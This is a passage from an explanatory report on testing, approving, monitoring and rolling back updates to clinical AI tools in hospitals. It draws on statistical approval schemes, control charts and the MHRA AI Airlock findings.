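Stricter tests also reject more good updates. An update with an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level has only about a 46% chance of passing at the 0.5% level with the same number of cases. The maker would need about 89% more cases to restore the 80% chance. A strict allowance would also run out eventually, after which no update could pass. Feng and colleagues avoid this by counting only the tests in a recent period, so the maker gets some of its allowance back as old tests drop out. In one of their schemes, a maker also earns more allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark.

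The cost in their simulations was mostly delay. In one, the maker kept retraining a model on a growing set of patients, which generally improved it:

| Approval policy | Average sensitivity over the period | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 57% | 57% |
| Limited error allowance, all approved versions as references | 83% | 95% |
| Latest version as the only reference | 84% | 96% |
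| Approve everything without a test | 92% | 96% |

Using the error allowance instead of an ordinary test made results only slightly worse. Testing at all did more harm, because patients kept using a worse version while evidence accumulated. Approving everything did best here only because the updates were good. It would have ruined the tool in the earlier simulation, where each version was slightly worse.

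These remedies work only if the patients and data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, a version could look better during its test and worse soon afterwards. With an error allowance, the tool ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if nobody had updated it. Average sensitivity over the whole period was closer, at 69% with updates and 71% without. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) is about finding approval rules that limit errors even when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest a practical compromise in which automatic tests handle routine updates and experts examine the tool thoroughly every couple of years.

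### Monitoring a version in use

Tests before release use data from past patients, so a hospital also has to monitor an update after release. Staff usually do this with a control chart. They plot a measure such as the weekly error rate and investigate when it crosses a limit it would rarely reach by chance.

Suppose reviewers check 400 AI-written summaries a week and normally find serious errors in 2% of them, or eight. If they investigate whenever they find 17 or more, they will have a false alarm about once in five years. But if the error rate rises to 3%, this rule has only about a 10% chance of detecting the rise each week, so the average wait is around ten weeks. A cumulative chart is quicker because it adds up small excesses from week to week. If it tracks the excess over ten errors a week and triggers an alarm when the running excess reaches ten, it would typically detect the rise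 in five or six weeks, with a similar rate of false alarms.

When the line on the chart rises, running the old version on the same patients, with its output hidden, helps to show whether the new version is at fault. If only the new version gets worse, the update is the likely cause. If both get worse, the patients or the data have probably changed, and going back to the old version won't help.

A hospital can also limit the damage from a harmful update by releasing it to a random 5% of patients first. But rare harms are hard to detect in a small group. If 500 patients use the new version and none suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 6 in 1,000.

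Each of these methods depends on the hospital being able to return to the earlier version. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria or a plan for doing so, and the hospital's contract should address this too. The old version must remain available and be able to read the hospital's current data. That can be difficult when the model runs on another company's computers and the company retires old models. Returning to the old version may also bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. A hospital that can't go back needs a way to work without the tool temporarily.

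### What the AI Airlock and hospitals have found

One of TORTUS's two safeguards, designed to stop people manipulating the model, worked well in a virtual test but had no significant effect in real consultations, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. The other safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings and presumably accounts for most of the fall in out-of-scope notes. Testing only on artificial cases would have overstated the first safeguard's benefit in practice.

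The MHRA also found reason to monitor the people who check the output. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in live use, so roughly one in 90 of the items it recorded was wrong. Participants in the Airlock's workshops expected users to check less carefully as they got used to such reliable output. More errors could therefore reach patients even if a later version is more accurate. For example, if errors fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 notes but the share that doctors catch drops from 80% to 50%, the number of missed errors rises from four to five. Hospitals can measure how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit, though a short review may also mean that the note was good.

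Safe Summarisation offers a model for connecting monitoring to updates. The team tracked measures such as invented content and missing information in daily use, and stopped any planned change that failed to meet the threshold for one of them. The team confirmed that using one language model to grade another's summaries was not enough by itself, so clinicians still had to check the grading.

Thresholds were hard to set elsewhere. Octopath, which examines tissue samples for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but the figure changed from week to week with the mix of patients. An automatic rule could have rejected a good update in a week when measured sensitivity was low. By contrast, with a million cases for each version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.8% would be highly statistically significant but might not matter to patients. The MHRA therefore wants makers to justify their thresholds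 on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

The Airlock's evidence is limited because companies wrote their own case studies and four of the seven products took part only in simulations. The programme is better at exposing problems than at proving that a particular solution works. Its third phase has three years of funding, and *AI Airlock*, the programme's official page, lists it as open for applications.

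Hospitals' experience suggests tracking several measures that change at different speeds. The number of alerts can change within days, as it did at the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020. The share of alerts left unresolved, which Penda tracked, shows whether clinicians act on the advice. Accuracy takes longer to measure. The weekly checks for drift at the Mass General Brigham hospitals are reassuring only about the version they covered.

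### When an update should go back a stage

A hospital needs a rule for how much of the staged adoption process to repeat after an update. A workable one is to return the tool to the earliest stage whose evidence the update might have made out of date. Silent running tests the tool's output, a supervised pilot shows how clinicians use it, and a randomised rollout tests whether it improves care.

| Size of change | Example | Where the update goes |
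|---|---|---|
| Minor | A security fix that should leave every score unchanged | It stays in wider use if a replay of stored cases gives the same scores |
| Moderate | The maker retrains a sepsis predictor on newer records, with the same inputs, screen and purpose | Silent running beside the old version, then release to a random share of patients |
| Major | An assistant moves to a different family of language model, or clinicians no longer confirm its output | Silent running, a supervised pilot and a new randomised comparison |

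The replay helps catch updates wrongly labelled as minor. If a supposed security fix changes the scores, it no longer counts as a minor update. Language models can word the same answer differently each time, so the hospital has to compare their rate of serious errors instead of the exact text.

The results of silent running can also move an update into a higher category. The retrained sepsis predictor would become a major update if it raised twice as many alerts as the old version.

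The last example in the table shows why the hospital can't classify an update by how much code has changed. One possibility raised for DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool in the Airlock, was to gradually stop requiring clinicians to confirm its results. The model would stay the same, but its mistakes would reach patients directly. Earlier evidence about clinicians using the tool wouldn't show that it was safe without them.

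Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each raise the number of alerts by 2% raise it by 22% together. The hospital should therefore compare each update with both the version now in use and the version last tested in a randomised comparison. If the hospital allows a total change of 10%, the fifth of these updates would exceed the limit and go back to an earlier stage.

Urgent safety fixes need an exception, since a hospital shouldn't leave a known fault in place during eight weeks of testing. It can install the fix at once, or switch the tool off if the fix looks riskier than going without the tool, and complete the missing test stages afterwards. The exception should expire on a fixed date. The vendor should not decide what counts as urgent, or whether a change is minor, because it saves money each time an update skips a test.
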